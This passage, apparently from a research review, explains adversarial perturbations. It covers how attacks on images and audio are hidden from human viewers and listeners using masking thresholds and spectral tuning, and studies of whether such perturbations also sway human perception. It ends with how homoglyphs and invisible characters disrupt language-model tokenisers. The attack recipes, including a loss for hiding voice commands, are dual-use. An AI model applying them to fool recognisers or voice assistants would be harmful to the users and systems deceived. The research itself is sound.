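Suppose ε is 8 steps and the picture has thresholds of 12 in the grass, 9 along a fence and 3 in the sky. The method's second step gives 8, 4.5 and 0.5, and the third reduces the sky's share to 0.125. A change that small disappears when the attacker rounds the values to save an ordinary image file, so the sky stays unchanged. Zhang and colleagues report that their method lowered the attack success rate slightly, which is to be expected because the attack gives up most of its budget in smooth areas.

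### Matching the picture's spectrum

Visibility also depends on how fine the noise is. Gradual shading consists of low spatial frequencies, and fine detail consists of high ones. *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) computes a separate visibility threshold for each frequency band. Attackers seem fairly free to choose the band. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), 79% of attacks on vision-language models succeeded when confined to low frequencies, and 82% when confined to high frequencies.

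Noise that is hard to see in a picture can still be obvious in the picture's frequency spectrum. *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021) found strong, well-localised signals there and used them to detect attacked pictures with simple classifiers. An attacker may therefore have to get past a software filter as well as a viewer.

Masatomo Yoshida and Masahiro Okuda published an attack called IFAP in December 2025. Doshisha University's *Stress-Testing AI Vision Systems* (2026) explains that IFAP computes a perturbation from gradients and then adjusts its frequencies to follow the spectrum of the picture under attack, so a finely textured picture gets fine noise and a smooth one gets mostly smooth noise. The altered pictures resembled the originals more closely than those from earlier attacks and still misled a wide range of models, and the attack held up better under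 JPEG compression and blurring. The evidence that the pictures look more natural comes from automated measures, one of which Yoshida and Okuda developed.

### Learned perceptual distances

Researchers can train a network to predict which differences people notice, instead of writing rules about brightness and texture. The best-known example is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), from 2018. It passes two pictures through an image network, compares the activations at each convolutional layer, and combines the differences into a single distance. Its developers fitted it to people's judgments of which of two distorted pictures looked more like an original. In 2020, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues limited attacks by LPIPS distance instead of a norm, and found that LPIPS agreed well with people's judgments of adversarial examples.

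But LPIPS is itself a neural network, so it is open to attack. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, collected 12,227 cases in which everyone asked agreed on which of two distorted pictures was closer to the original. They perturbed the closer picture until its measured distance from the original exceeded that of the other picture. Imperceptible perturbations could reverse the order under every measure they tested, including traditional ones such as SSIM. Attacks computed on LPIPS also transferred to other measures.

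In these attacks, the LPIPS distance is large although the picture looks unchanged. A budget based on LPIPS would therefore exclude some invisible perturbations, and a model trained only on attacks within that budget might remain vulnerable to them.

### Attacks with no norm budget

Some attacks have no norm budget and rely on changes that are meant to look natural, such as a different wall colour. Their developers often described the results as imperceptible, but few had tested this on people. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested six of these "unrestricted" attacks on people. Three change colours, and three use diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. All six attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

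The study had 346 participants, who had all passed tests for colour-blindness, comprehension and attention. Each rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered by a single attack, for 34,600 ratings on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Participants saw the pictures one at a time, without the original for comparison.

An ordinary significance test can't show that an attack is imperceptible, because a study with too few participants can miss a difference between real and altered pictures. Fazlija and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, which assumes that the average ratings differ by more than a set margin. An attack passes only if the data rule out a difference beyond that margin in either direction. The researchers set the margin at 0.2 points because the average rating of real pictures varied by about that much across millions of randomly drawn groups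 of 50 participants.

None of the attacks passed. The last column of the table combines each attack's rank on seven automated measures of image quality, where a higher score is better.

| Attack | Success on the model | Rating of altered pictures | Rating of real pictures | Gap | Automated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv (colour) | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 | 16 |
| cAdv (colour) | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 | 18 |
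| Natural Color Fool (colour) | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 | 29 |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 | 17 |
| AdvPP (diffusion) | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 14 |
| ACA (diffusion) | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 | 11 |

Even the smallest gap, for AdvPP, is more than five times the margin. AdvPP also misled the model least often, while Natural Color Fool misled it most often and was the easiest for people to spot. Participants who saw pictures from AdvPP or ACA gave lower ratings to the real photographs mixed in with them, apparently because they had become less sure what a real photograph looked like.

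The automated measures ranked the attacks almost in reverse, with Natural Color Fool far ahead. This is a reason to be cautious about IFAP's results until people have rated its pictures, although its developers used different measures. GPT-4o rated the same pictures on the same scale and was a better substitute for human raters. It rated 89% to 95% of the altered pictures from four of the attacks negatively, but only 61% of ACA's and 29% of AdvPP's.

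The attacks in the study were easier to notice because participants knew that some pictures were altered and were looking for signs of it, and because fooling a robust model probably requires larger changes than fooling a standard one. Fazlija and colleagues did not test attacks within a small norm budget, so their results don't apply to those attacks.

### Hiding a perturbation in sound

Masking also occurs in hearing, where a loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. MP3 compression uses this effect to discard parts of a recording that nobody would hear, and an attacker can put a perturbation in those same parts.

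In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), Qin, Carlini and colleagues first calculate how loud an added sound can be at each frequency before a listener would hear it. They divide the recording into short overlapping windows, compute the energy at each frequency, and find the peaks in each window that are loud enough to mask other sounds. Each peak raises the hearing threshold at its own frequency and, by smaller amounts, at nearby frequencies. Adding these effects to the threshold of hearing in silence gives the masking threshold θ(k) for each frequency k.

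The attack then minimises a loss with two parts:

L(x + δ, t) + α · average over k of max(p(k) − θ(k), 0).

The first part is low when the speech recogniser outputs the target sentence t. The second part penalises the perturbation wherever its level p(k), in decibels, is above the threshold. Suppose the thresholds at three frequencies are 55, 40 and 30 decibels, and the perturbation's levels are 50, 38 and 33. Only the last exceeds its threshold, by 3 decibels, so the average penalty is 1. The loudest component, at 50 decibels, adds no penalty because the recording drowns it out.

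Qin and colleagues found it hard to minimise both parts from the start. They therefore first look for a small perturbation that produces the target sentence, with α = 0 and a gradually tightening limit on the L∞ norm. Then they remove the limit and add the masking penalty, raising α when the attack succeeds and lowering it when the attack keeps failing. This worked for all 1,000 recordings in their tests.

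### What listeners heard

A listener might notice the hidden command, or only that something is wrong with the recording. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) tested both in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*. They used hearing thresholds from MP3 compression to hide commands for the speech recogniser Kaldi from human listeners. In a soundproofed room, 22 people listened to original and altered recordings through headphones and transcribed them. They got 12.59% of the words wrong in the originals and 12.61% in the altered ones, and nobody understood the hidden text. Even when they heard the perturbation by itself, they did not recognise it as speech.

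In another test, Schönherr and colleagues asked 30 listeners to compare the sound quality of altered speech, music and birdsong directly with the originals, and excluded three whose ratings were unreliable. The other 27 rated attacks that used the hearing thresholds above attacks that did not, but usually rated the originals higher still. The altered version came close to the original for one recording of birdsong.

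Qin and colleagues ran three online listening tests with 80 people, three of whom they excluded. In a later study, *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi asked 25 colleagues and friends similar questions about an attack that uses a more detailed model of masking. The table compares each attack with one that limits only the size of the perturbation.

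| Test | Study | Original | With masking | Without masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise or other flaws in a single recording | Qin and colleagues | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| | Ettenhofer and colleagues | 18% | 64% | 86% |
| Judged the recording identical to the original | Qin and colleagues | 85% | 76% | 24% |
| | Ettenhofer and colleagues | 90% | 44% | 0% |
| Picked the original from a pair | Qin and colleagues | – | 66% | 82% |
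| | Ettenhofer and colleagues | – | 80% | 80% |

In the study by Qin and colleagues, people who heard a single recording did not report noise significantly more often for the masked attack than for clean speech. But when they heard both versions, they preferred the clean one 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Listeners in the later study noticed the masked attack much more often. The reason for the difference isn't clear, because the two studies used different speech recognisers, attacks and questions. The later study also had only two recordings per person for each kind of attack.

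The later study also shows that overall loudness poorly predicts what people hear. Its masked perturbations were about 16 decibels louder relative to the speech than the unmasked ones, or roughly 37 times as much energy, yet listeners ranked the masked versions higher for quality.

All these results are for recordings fed directly to the speech recogniser as files. An attack played through a loudspeaker also has to survive echoes, which requires a more audible perturbation. When Qin and colleagues optimised their attack over many simulated rooms, about half the recordings produced the target sentence in new simulated rooms. However, 83% of listeners heard noise in them, compared with 6% for clean speech. Ettenhofer and colleagues played their attacks in a real office. None produced the exact target phrase in the main test, but 8.4% did after the team matched the simulated echoes to the office.

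### When an attack has to be invisible

Hiding an attack is worthwhile only if someone who noticed it would stop it, and Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling case in which the altered input had to look exactly like the original. Researchers often motivate this work with the example of a stop sign subtly changed to mislead a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues reply that an attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag on it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light.

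The objection is strongest where nobody inspects the input, as with a stolen phone or malware. Borji adds the example of systems that verify millions of faces, where having a person check each picture would defeat the purpose of automating the task. The objection also holds where the audience wants the attack to succeed, as with the pirated boxing match.

It is weaker where a guard or bystander might intervene, but even there the attacker seldom has to match a particular original. An intruder at a guarded entrance needs a face that looks real, and the guard may never have seen the intruder's own face. The most relevant experiments for this kind of attack are therefore SCOOTER, the single-recording tests and others in which people judge a picture or recording by itself. Direct comparisons with the original set a stricter standard than the attacker must meet. The attacker can often choose the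 original too, and Schönherr and colleagues recommend music or birdsong because speech is harder to cover up.

Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack can be easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone detects it. They consider hidden commands to a voice assistant a plausible case, but only if someone is in the room to hear the recording and the assistant doesn't reveal the attack by answering aloud. Some attacks on voice assistants may not need to be hidden. Schönherr and colleagues mention that Amazon's devices have responded to an ordinary spoken purchase command in a television commercial.

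## Whether the same perturbations change what people see

Nobody can compute a gradient through a human brain, so an attack on a person has to be designed on a surrogate model and then transfer to the person. Noticing the perturbation is different from being influenced by it. A viewer may see nothing wrong with a perturbed photograph of a cat and still be slightly more inclined to answer "dog", or may see noise all over it and find it no more like a dog. Experiments therefore measure which way people's answers shift and compare this with the shift in a model's answers.

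### Brief glimpses

Elsayed and colleagues attacked ten convolutional networks at once to make transfer more likely. In front of each network they put a layer that blurred the picture more towards its edges, as the eye does, so that the attack could not rely on detail a viewer would not see. The L∞ budget was 32 of the 255 brightness steps. Changes of that size are visible, but people with plenty of time would generally still name the right class.

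The 38 participants sat 61 cm from a screen. Each picture appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten high-contrast random patterns of 20 milliseconds each. Participants then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". People make mistakes even on ordinary pictures when they see them so briefly, so a perturbation with a small effect can measurably change their error rate.

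Noise might cause errors simply by lowering a picture's quality. To control for this, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture, which kept its size and texture but stopped it lining up with the objects. The flipped perturbations changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures, while the upright ones succeeded on 57% to 89%. People also made more errors with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the same data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* and put the difference at between 4 and 9 percentage points. For cats and dogs, 22 of the 35 participants were less accurate with the upright perturbations.

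The flipped control has a weakness, because upright noise may cover the parts of a picture that distinguish a cat from a dog, while flipped noise covers other parts. Even when Veerabadran's team gave 50 people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, the error rate was 13.5% with upright noise and 8.9% with flipped noise. The team accepts that covered details may explain some of the original effect.

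Another of Elsayed's conditions avoids this problem by showing participants pictures for which both available answers were wrong, such as an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" in a session about cats and dogs. The budget here was 40 steps. Damage to the picture would give people no reason to prefer "dog" to "cat", yet they chose the targeted class more than half the time in all three pairs of classes.

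### Guessing the machine's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to guess the label a machine had given a picture. Many of the pictures were "fooling images", patterns that look meaningless but that a network confidently labels as a familiar object. For example, a network labelled one set of red cross-hatched lines a baseball. Other pictures were coloured static, altered digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer-generated objects with misleading textures. Most of the pictures were not subtly altered photographs.

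Across eight experiments, between 81% and 98% of participants agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) objected that these percentages show how many people agreed at all, but not how much they agreed. With 48 pictures and 48 possible labels, everyone who matched the machine at least twice counted as agreeing with it, as did half of those who matched it once. By that measure, about 45% of participants guessing at random would count as agreeing. The table compares the original figures with the average agreement that Dujmović and colleagues report.

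| Pictures and alternatives | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images, all 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static, eight pictures | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, nine other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
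| Photographs with a noisy corner, two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Textured 3D objects, two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

Agreement is above chance in every row, but modest in most. When participants chose from 48 labels, none of the 335 matched the machine on as many as half of the pictures. A few pictures accounted for much of the agreement. For example, one fooling image for "chainlink fence" looks like a chainlink fence. Agreement on 21 of the 48 pictures was at or below chance.

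Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were ruling out labels by colour or shape. They took ten of the fooling images and gave each one three rival labels that shared its obvious features. For example, the rival labels for an orange curve that a network labelled a volcano were lighter, missile and table lamp. People chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, against 25% for guessing. When the rival labels were random, they chose it 49.8% of the time. The network had been more than 99% confident with all 1,000 of its labels available, so people were not using the same information as the network to tell a volcano from a table lamp.

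The choice of image mattered as much as the choice of labels. For the same ten classes, agreement between people and the network was well above chance on the fooling images that other people had rated most like the class, and below chance on those rated least like it. When the researchers generated new static-like images, agreement was at chance, and no single image did better. Choosing images that misled at least nine of ten networks did not help. With carefully chosen rival labels, two networks agreed more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time.

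These results rule out any general ability to read adversarial images as a network does. They provide little evidence about small perturbations to photographs, which neither team tested in this way. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the well-known altered panda, even when forced to choose. They attributed this expected failure partly to limits of eyesight, since a person can't use a signal the eye does not pick up.

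### Comparing two versions with unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues tested small perturbations, which changed pixels by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 brightness steps. People will call a photograph of an omelette an omelette whatever faint noise it contains, so the researchers showed two versions of the same photograph side by side, with different perturbations, and asked which looked more like a cat. The photograph itself favours neither answer, so even a weak influence from the perturbations can show up. The pictures stayed on the screen until the participant chose.

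Each experiment had nearly 400 participants, divided among four target classes or pairs of classes. Eight of the 104 trials had an obvious answer, and the researchers excluded people who got these wrong. The perturbations came from six networks, and the attack averaged over random rotations, sizes and positions because participants viewed different screens from different distances.

Three experiments used different pairs, so that an alternative explanation for one would fail for another.

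| Pair of pictures | What the comparison rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A cat, perturbed to be more or less cat-like | Confusion about an odd question | One version may just be sharper than the other |
| Another object, perturbed towards "cat", with the same noise mirrored left to right in the other version | An effect of the noise's size or overall texture | People may choose the version that looks more distorted |
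| Another object, perturbed towards "cat" in one version and "truck" in the other | Any preference that ignores the question, such as one for sharper or more distorted pictures | People may interpret the odd question differently |

The last design is the most convincing because people saw the same two pictures under both questions, and their choices changed with the question. Someone who always picked the noisier picture would have agreed with the attack half the time. For the mirrored noise, the researchers also checked directly whether distortion explained people's choices. It did not, although people found the unmirrored version more distorted.

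In all three experiments, people chose in the direction of the attack more often than chance, by about 3 to 5 percentage points in the first and 5 to 7 in the other two. The effect appeared for every target class and grew with the perturbation budget. Even at a budget of 2 steps, people choosing between pairs such as "cat" and "truck" chose in the direction of the attack on 52% of trials. A network that wasn't used to compute the attack did so on 85.3%.

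The gap is larger than it looks from the two percentages, because guessing alone gives 50%. If a chooser follows the perturbation on a share q of trials and guesses on the rest, it agrees with the attack on a share q + (1 − q)/2 of all trials. Solving for q gives 4% for people and 71% for the network. Inattention may explain some of the human shortfall, but most of it must be a real difference in sensitivity, because people made relatively few errors when they classified single attacked pictures, even at 16 steps.

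Veerabadran and colleagues also compared perturbations from convolutional networks with those from vision transformers. Each kind influenced people when tested separately, with agreement of 51.5% and 52.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. When people chose directly between the two kinds at 16 steps, they picked the transformer's version as more like the target class about 61% of the time. The transformers' perturbations contained more edges, and people tended slightly to prefer the version with more edges. Because transformers resemble the visual cortex less than convolutional networks do, the researchers attribute the shared sensitivity to patterns in natural images that both people and networks have learned, rather than to similar design.

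They raise the possibility that an effect too weak to matter for one viewer could matter across a large population. An attacker might, for example, try to make a politician look less trustworthy. But all their target classes were physical objects, and they leave open whether an attack can influence an impression such as trustworthiness.

### Perturbations from robust models

Using a different surrogate produces a far larger effect. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compared perturbations from a standard ResNet-50 with perturbations from adversarially trained versions. The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, with no masking pattern afterwards, and then chose which of nine kinds of animal it showed.

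At an L2 budget of 30, untargeted attacks on a robust model changed about 90% of people's answers, while attacks on the standard model changed almost none. In targeted attacks on the robust model, people chose the attacker's class about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Targeted attacks on the standard model again had no effect. As a control, the researchers blended each photograph with a real picture of the target class, within the same budget. This didn't lead people to choose the target class either, so the size of the change can't explain the result.

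The budget sounds large next to the others, but it applies to the whole picture. With 150,528 values on a scale from 0 to 1, an L2 change of 30 gives a typical change per value of

30/√150,528 = 30/388 = 0.077,

or about 20 of the 255 brightness steps. (This is the root mean square, which counts large changes more heavily than a plain average.) The table compares this with the other budgets.

| Study | Models attacked | Change per value, in brightness steps | Viewing time | Effect on people |
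|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | Ten standard networks | At most 32 | 63–71 ms | 4 to 9 points more errors than with flipped noise |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | Six standard networks | At most 2 | Unlimited | 52% of choices follow the attack, against 50% by chance |
| Gaziv and colleagues | One standard network | About 20 | 200 ms | Almost none |
| Gaziv and colleagues | One robust network | About 20 | 200 ms | About 90% of answers change |

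The robust model's perturbations are thus ten times as large as the smallest that Veerabadran's team used, slightly larger than their largest, and smaller than Elsayed's. An L2 budget also lets the attacker concentrate the change in fewer values. If only a tenth of the values changed, each could change by about 62 steps, enough to redraw an ear or a beak. These changes are visible, since they far exceed the roughly 2 steps per value at which viewers noticed noise on the macaw in the experiment by Sen and colleagues.

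Random noise within a budget of 30 hardly affects what people recognise. Two photographs in ImageNet are typically about 130 apart, so the altered picture remains much closer to the original than to an ordinary photograph of the other animal. Gaziv's team calls these short routes between classes "wormholes". The alterations also worked on photographs found on the internet, for which people chose the target class 55% of the time.

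Perturbations made with a robust model affect people much more because adversarial training discourages the model from using non-robust features. An attacker has to alter robust features to change the model's answer, and people apparently use some of the same features. The dimpled manifold model similarly predicts that attacks on robust models will start to resemble the target class. Training against larger attacks does not always increase the effect on people. Perturbations from a model trained against L2 attacks of size 3 influenced people more efficiently than those from models trained at size 1 or 10. Perturbations also had to be about twice as large to change people's answers as often as they changed a second robust model's.

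Perturbations made with the standard model had almost no effect at 20 steps, whereas Veerabadran's team found an effect at 2. This may be partly because naming an animal is a much less sensitive test than comparing two versions of one photograph. Veerabadran's team also attacked several networks together, which helps perturbations transfer.

The same method can make pictures easier to recognise. *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) used a robust model to perturb pictures towards their correct class, and people's accuracy on 16 kinds of animal rose as the perturbation budget increased. Ordinary adjustments to lighting and contrast did not help, although they changed the pixels more. This is good evidence that the perturbations carry information about the class, since noise that only damaged a picture could not improve accuracy.

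Talbot and colleagues then used enhanced pictures to teach beginners to identify moths, skin lesions and tissue samples. On new, unaltered pictures, these beginners' accuracy above chance was 33% to 72% higher than that of people trained on ordinary pictures. The teaching also started with pictures the model rated as easy, so the perturbations were not responsible for the whole gain.

### Pictures that no longer show what their label says

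If a perturbation makes nearly everyone see a dog as a bird, the picture may now show a bird, and the people who call it one may be right. Elsayed's team relied on viewers with unlimited time to confirm that the right answer had not changed. Many of the pictures made with robust models would fail that check.

This is a practical problem for measuring robustness, because tests such as AutoAttack keep the original label. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, checked how often that label still fits. Their best CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 73.71% at an L∞ budget of 8/255, so it misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team classified the attacked versions of those pictures, then the originals.

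On average, people correctly classified about 64% of the attacked pictures they were shown. If they would also classify the other 7,371 pictures correctly, human accuracy on the whole attacked set would be 90.46%. The researchers had separately fitted curves to the performance of many robust models, and these curves predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited data and computation.

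The match is striking, but the human figure is rough because it comes from three raters who knew the project and never saw the 7,371 pictures. The attack also doesn't explain all their errors, since they misclassified more than a tenth of the unaltered versions, as one might expect with tiny pictures that are difficult for a good model. And because the attack was aimed at the model, not the raters, the 90% doesn't measure how well people would withstand an attack aimed at them.

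Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the attacked pictures invalid because neither the raters nor GPT-4 could reliably find the labelled object in them. In 39% of these, most of the raters gave the same wrong answer as the model. Others had no clear object. Leaving out the invalid pictures raises estimated human accuracy to 96.46% and the model's accuracy to 79.49%. Invalid pictures make a perfect score impossible, but the gap is about 17 points with or without them, so they do not explain why robust models trail people.

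### Evidence from the brain

Brain recordings could show whether a perturbation affects vision even when a person's answer stays the same. According to Veerabadran and colleagues, a 2019 brain-imaging study found that the early visual cortex represents adversarial perturbations differently from random noise. The perturbations couldn't affect behaviour without some such difference, but the difference doesn't show that they push perception towards the class the attacker chose.

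Experiments on monkeys come closer to that. In 2020, Li Yuan and colleagues trained a network to predict the responses of face-selective neurons in macaques and used it to alter pictures towards a chosen category. Both monkeys and people responded as predicted, although the changes were easy to see. Reznik and colleagues describe several later studies in which images computed on robust networks also changed activity in the monkey visual cortex. One, from 2026, found that robust networks gave stronger control over the neurons than standard networks did.

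McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard*, used existing brain scans of four people looking at 1,000 photographs, none of which had been attacked. They focused on three brain regions that respond most to faces, bodies or scenes. For each of 14 standard networks and several robust ones, they fitted a weighted sum of the network's activations to predict the response in these regions, and then attacked the predictions.

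All the networks predicted ordinary responses about equally well, but they differed greatly under attack. Perturbations too small to see could change a standard network's prediction from a strong response to a weak one, while shuffled noise of the same size had little effect. These perturbations rarely transferred to other networks. If two models of the same brain region are sensitive to unrelated changes, at least one must misrepresent what the region responds to.

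It took a larger perturbation to shift the predictions of robust networks by the same amount. These larger perturbations transferred better and changed the pictures in ways that made sense to the eye. An attack meant to raise the predicted response of the face region made the picture more face-like, and one meant to lower it made the face less prominent. McNeal and Ratan Murty regard this as a reason to prefer robust networks as models of the brain. They present the altered pictures as predictions that someone still has to test by showing the pictures to people in a scanner.

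### Pictures on which robust models disagree

So far, robust models seem fairly similar to people in how they classify images, but a perturbation can move both a model and a person towards "bird" even if they draw the boundary of that category in different places. A more demanding test uses controversial stimuli, which are pictures designed to make two models confidently give different answers. People then classify the pictures, and researchers check which model's answers match theirs more closely.

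Tal Golan and colleagues introduced this test in 2020 with handwritten digits and small photographs. According to Reznik's team, people tended to agree with the robust model when it and a standard model disagreed. When two robust models disagreed, the pictures were often unrecognisable. That shows a difference between the models and people, but perhaps not a very interesting one, because no one had trained the models to handle pictures without recognisable content.

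Reznik's team (which includes Golan) later repeated the test with pictures that contain object-like forms. Instead of adjusting pixels, they adjusted the input to BigGAN, a network that generates images. They chose two robust models f and g and two classes A and B, and searched for a picture x that minimises

−log f(A | x) − log g(B | x),

where f(A | x) is the probability that f gives to class A. This sum is close to zero only if f is nearly certain of A and g is nearly certain of B. The search needs no gradients, so masked gradients can't distort it.

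Four leading robust ImageNet models, two convolutional networks and two transformers, formed six pairs. There were eight classes, such as "lion" and "race car", and three pictures for each combination, for a total of 1,008 pictures. Sixty people each judged 168 pictures with no time limit, so that ten people judged each picture. They chose between the two labels on which the models had disagreed and rated how sure they were.

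Each of the four models agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another model. The majority answer of the other nine viewers predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. People's uncertainty doesn't explain the difference, because the models matched them only 48.0% to 52.6% of the time even when people said they were certain.

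The design guaranteed part of this result. The two models in each pair always gave opposite answers, so every human choice agreed with exactly one of them, and the average agreement across all four models had to be about 50%. But individual models could have differed. If one model's decision boundaries had matched people's, it could have reached about 86% agreement while the others fell well below 50%. In fact, people did not significantly favour either model in any of the six pairs.

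Models that played no part in designing the pictures give a better measure of the general gap between models and people. Reznik's team tested 17 other robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard. On average, they agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, whereas two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The best model reached 73.2%, and models with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people noticeably more often.

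The comparison is still a little unfair to the models, because an attacker can search for pictures that expose one network's weaknesses but can't yet do the same for one person. People might also have individual weaknesses that this kind of test can't find. The comparison with the 17 additional models is fairer, since the search did not target them either.

### How both findings can hold

Gaziv's experiment starts from a photograph and alters it in the direction that changes a robust model's answer fastest. It succeeds if the alteration also changes a person's answer. Reznik's experiment searches for images on which two models disagree, without starting from a particular photograph. A model can do well on Gaziv's test and badly on Reznik's.

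Suppose a person and a robust model both judge pictures by two measurements, x₁ and x₂. The person's score is 3x₁ + x₂ and the model's is 3x₁ − x₂. A positive score means "dog" and a negative score means "cat". In ordinary photographs x₂ is close to 0, so the two nearly always agree. Take a photograph of a dog at (1, 0), where both scores are 3. The most efficient L2 attack on the model moves the picture in the direction (−3, 1), for instance to (−0.5, 0.5). The model's score falls to −2 and the person's to −1, so both answer "cat". But for a picture at (0.1, 1), which is unlike any photograph, the model's score is −0.7 and the person's is 1.3. Someone who searches for disagreements will find pictures like this one, even though attacks on the model transfer to the person.

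Adversarial training leaves room for such disagreements because it trains a model to keep its answer when a training picture changes within a small budget, but does not directly train it on larger changes. Reznik and colleagues offer this as the main explanation, and it fits their finding that extra robustness within the budget did not bring models closer to people.

The two studies also used different models. Gaziv's were trained against L2 attacks, while all of Reznik's were trained against L∞ attacks of 4/255. Gaziv and colleagues report that L∞-trained models were significantly worse at steering people towards a chosen class, so the kind of adversarial training may explain some of the contrast. Running Reznik's test on L2-trained models would show how much.

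### What brief viewing and feedback contribute

In the visual cortex, signals also travel back from later stages of processing to earlier ones, and sideways within a stage. Elsayed and colleagues note that these feedback connections far outnumber the forward ones, whereas the networks they attacked had only forward connections. They kept the exposure short partly because a brief glimpse followed by a distracting pattern leaves less time for feedback, so a person's vision should work more like such a network.

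The perturbations misled hurried viewers but generally not viewers with time to look, so the researchers suggested that feedback in the brain protects people. The viewers' response times fit this idea. When both available answers were wrong, quick responses leaned significantly towards the attacker's class and slow ones did not. But people may also answer quickly because a perturbation works well on them, so response times can't establish whether feedback protects people.

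Later results show that the effect does not require a brief glimpse. Veerabadran's participants could look for as long as they liked and were still slightly biased, and Gaziv's results hardly changed between exposures of 100 and 800 milliseconds. Short exposures probably matter mainly because they help measure weak effects. They bring people's accuracy on ordinary pictures below 100%, which makes a small effect easier to detect. Asking people to compare two versions of one photograph also makes weak effects measurable, without a time limit.

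Feedback may still help to explain why perturbations from standard models affect people so little. Veerabadran and colleagues cite studies in which adding feedback or sideways connections made networks more robust. They also list other possible explanations, including that people learn from a richer visual world, use vision for more than naming objects, and see scenes in three dimensions. None of the experiments on people blocked or measured feedback. The robust ResNet-50 that changed 90% of people's answers has no feedback connections either, so a network can share many human sensitivities without them.

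## Why altered text misleads models while people can still read it

An image classifier works from the same picture that a person sees. With text, however, a person sees shapes on a screen, while a language model receives numbers that stand for the characters, which a tokeniser has grouped into tokens. Two texts can therefore look identical to a reader but have few tokens in common.

### From characters to tokens

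Unicode, the standard for storing text on computers, gives every character its own number. The Latin o and the Cyrillic о used in Russian have different numbers, but most fonts draw them the same way. Such lookalike characters are called homoglyphs.

Suppose a tokeniser's vocabulary contains the word "problem", the pieces "prob", "pro", "pr", "ble", "lem" and "el", and the individual Latin letters. Like BERT's, this tokeniser works from left to right and always takes the longest piece that fits.

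| On the screen | Change to the stored text | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| problem | None | problem |
| probelm | Two letters swapped | prob + el + m |
| problem | Cyrillic о instead of Latin o | pr + unknown + ble + m |
| problem | Invisible character after the b | prob + unknown + lem |

For the unaltered word "problem", the model looks up an embedding that training has adjusted on every text containing it. For the altered versions, it must infer the meaning from pieces learned mostly as parts of other words, and from a token that only marks a gap. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), a study of attacks on automatic fact-checkers, describes how characters outside the vocabulary lead to unknown tokens or the wrong word pieces. Many newer tokenisers instead split an unfamiliar character into its bytes, which preserves the information in a form rare in training. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (Dilworth, 2026)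 cites an earlier finding that replacing 10% of characters with homoglyphs altered the tokenisation 70% of the time.

Models that process text letter by letter have a similar weakness. Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, trained a version of ELMo, a language model that builds its representations of words from characters. In the character embeddings it learned, the nearest neighbours of "e" and "A" were mostly unrelated Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters, not accented versions of the same letter. Training on text alone does little to make a model treat "é" like "e", because the training data contains no information about what either looks like.

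### How people read jumbled words

A message that circulated online in 2003 cited nonexistent Cambridge University research to claim that the order of letters in a word doesn't matter as long as the first and last stay in place. In *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres* (2006), Rayner, White and colleagues measured how jumbled letters affect reading by tracking the eye movements of 30 students as they read 80 sentences. The researchers swapped neighbouring letters in all content words of more than four letters, about 40% of the words.

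| Position of the swap | Example | Words per minute | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | problem | 255 | – |
| Inside the word | probelm | 227 | 11% |
| End | problme | 189 | 26% |
| Beginning | rpoblem | 163 | 36% |

The students answered questions about the sentences accurately, although half said they hadn't understood a few of the words. Swapping letters in every word would probably have slowed them more.

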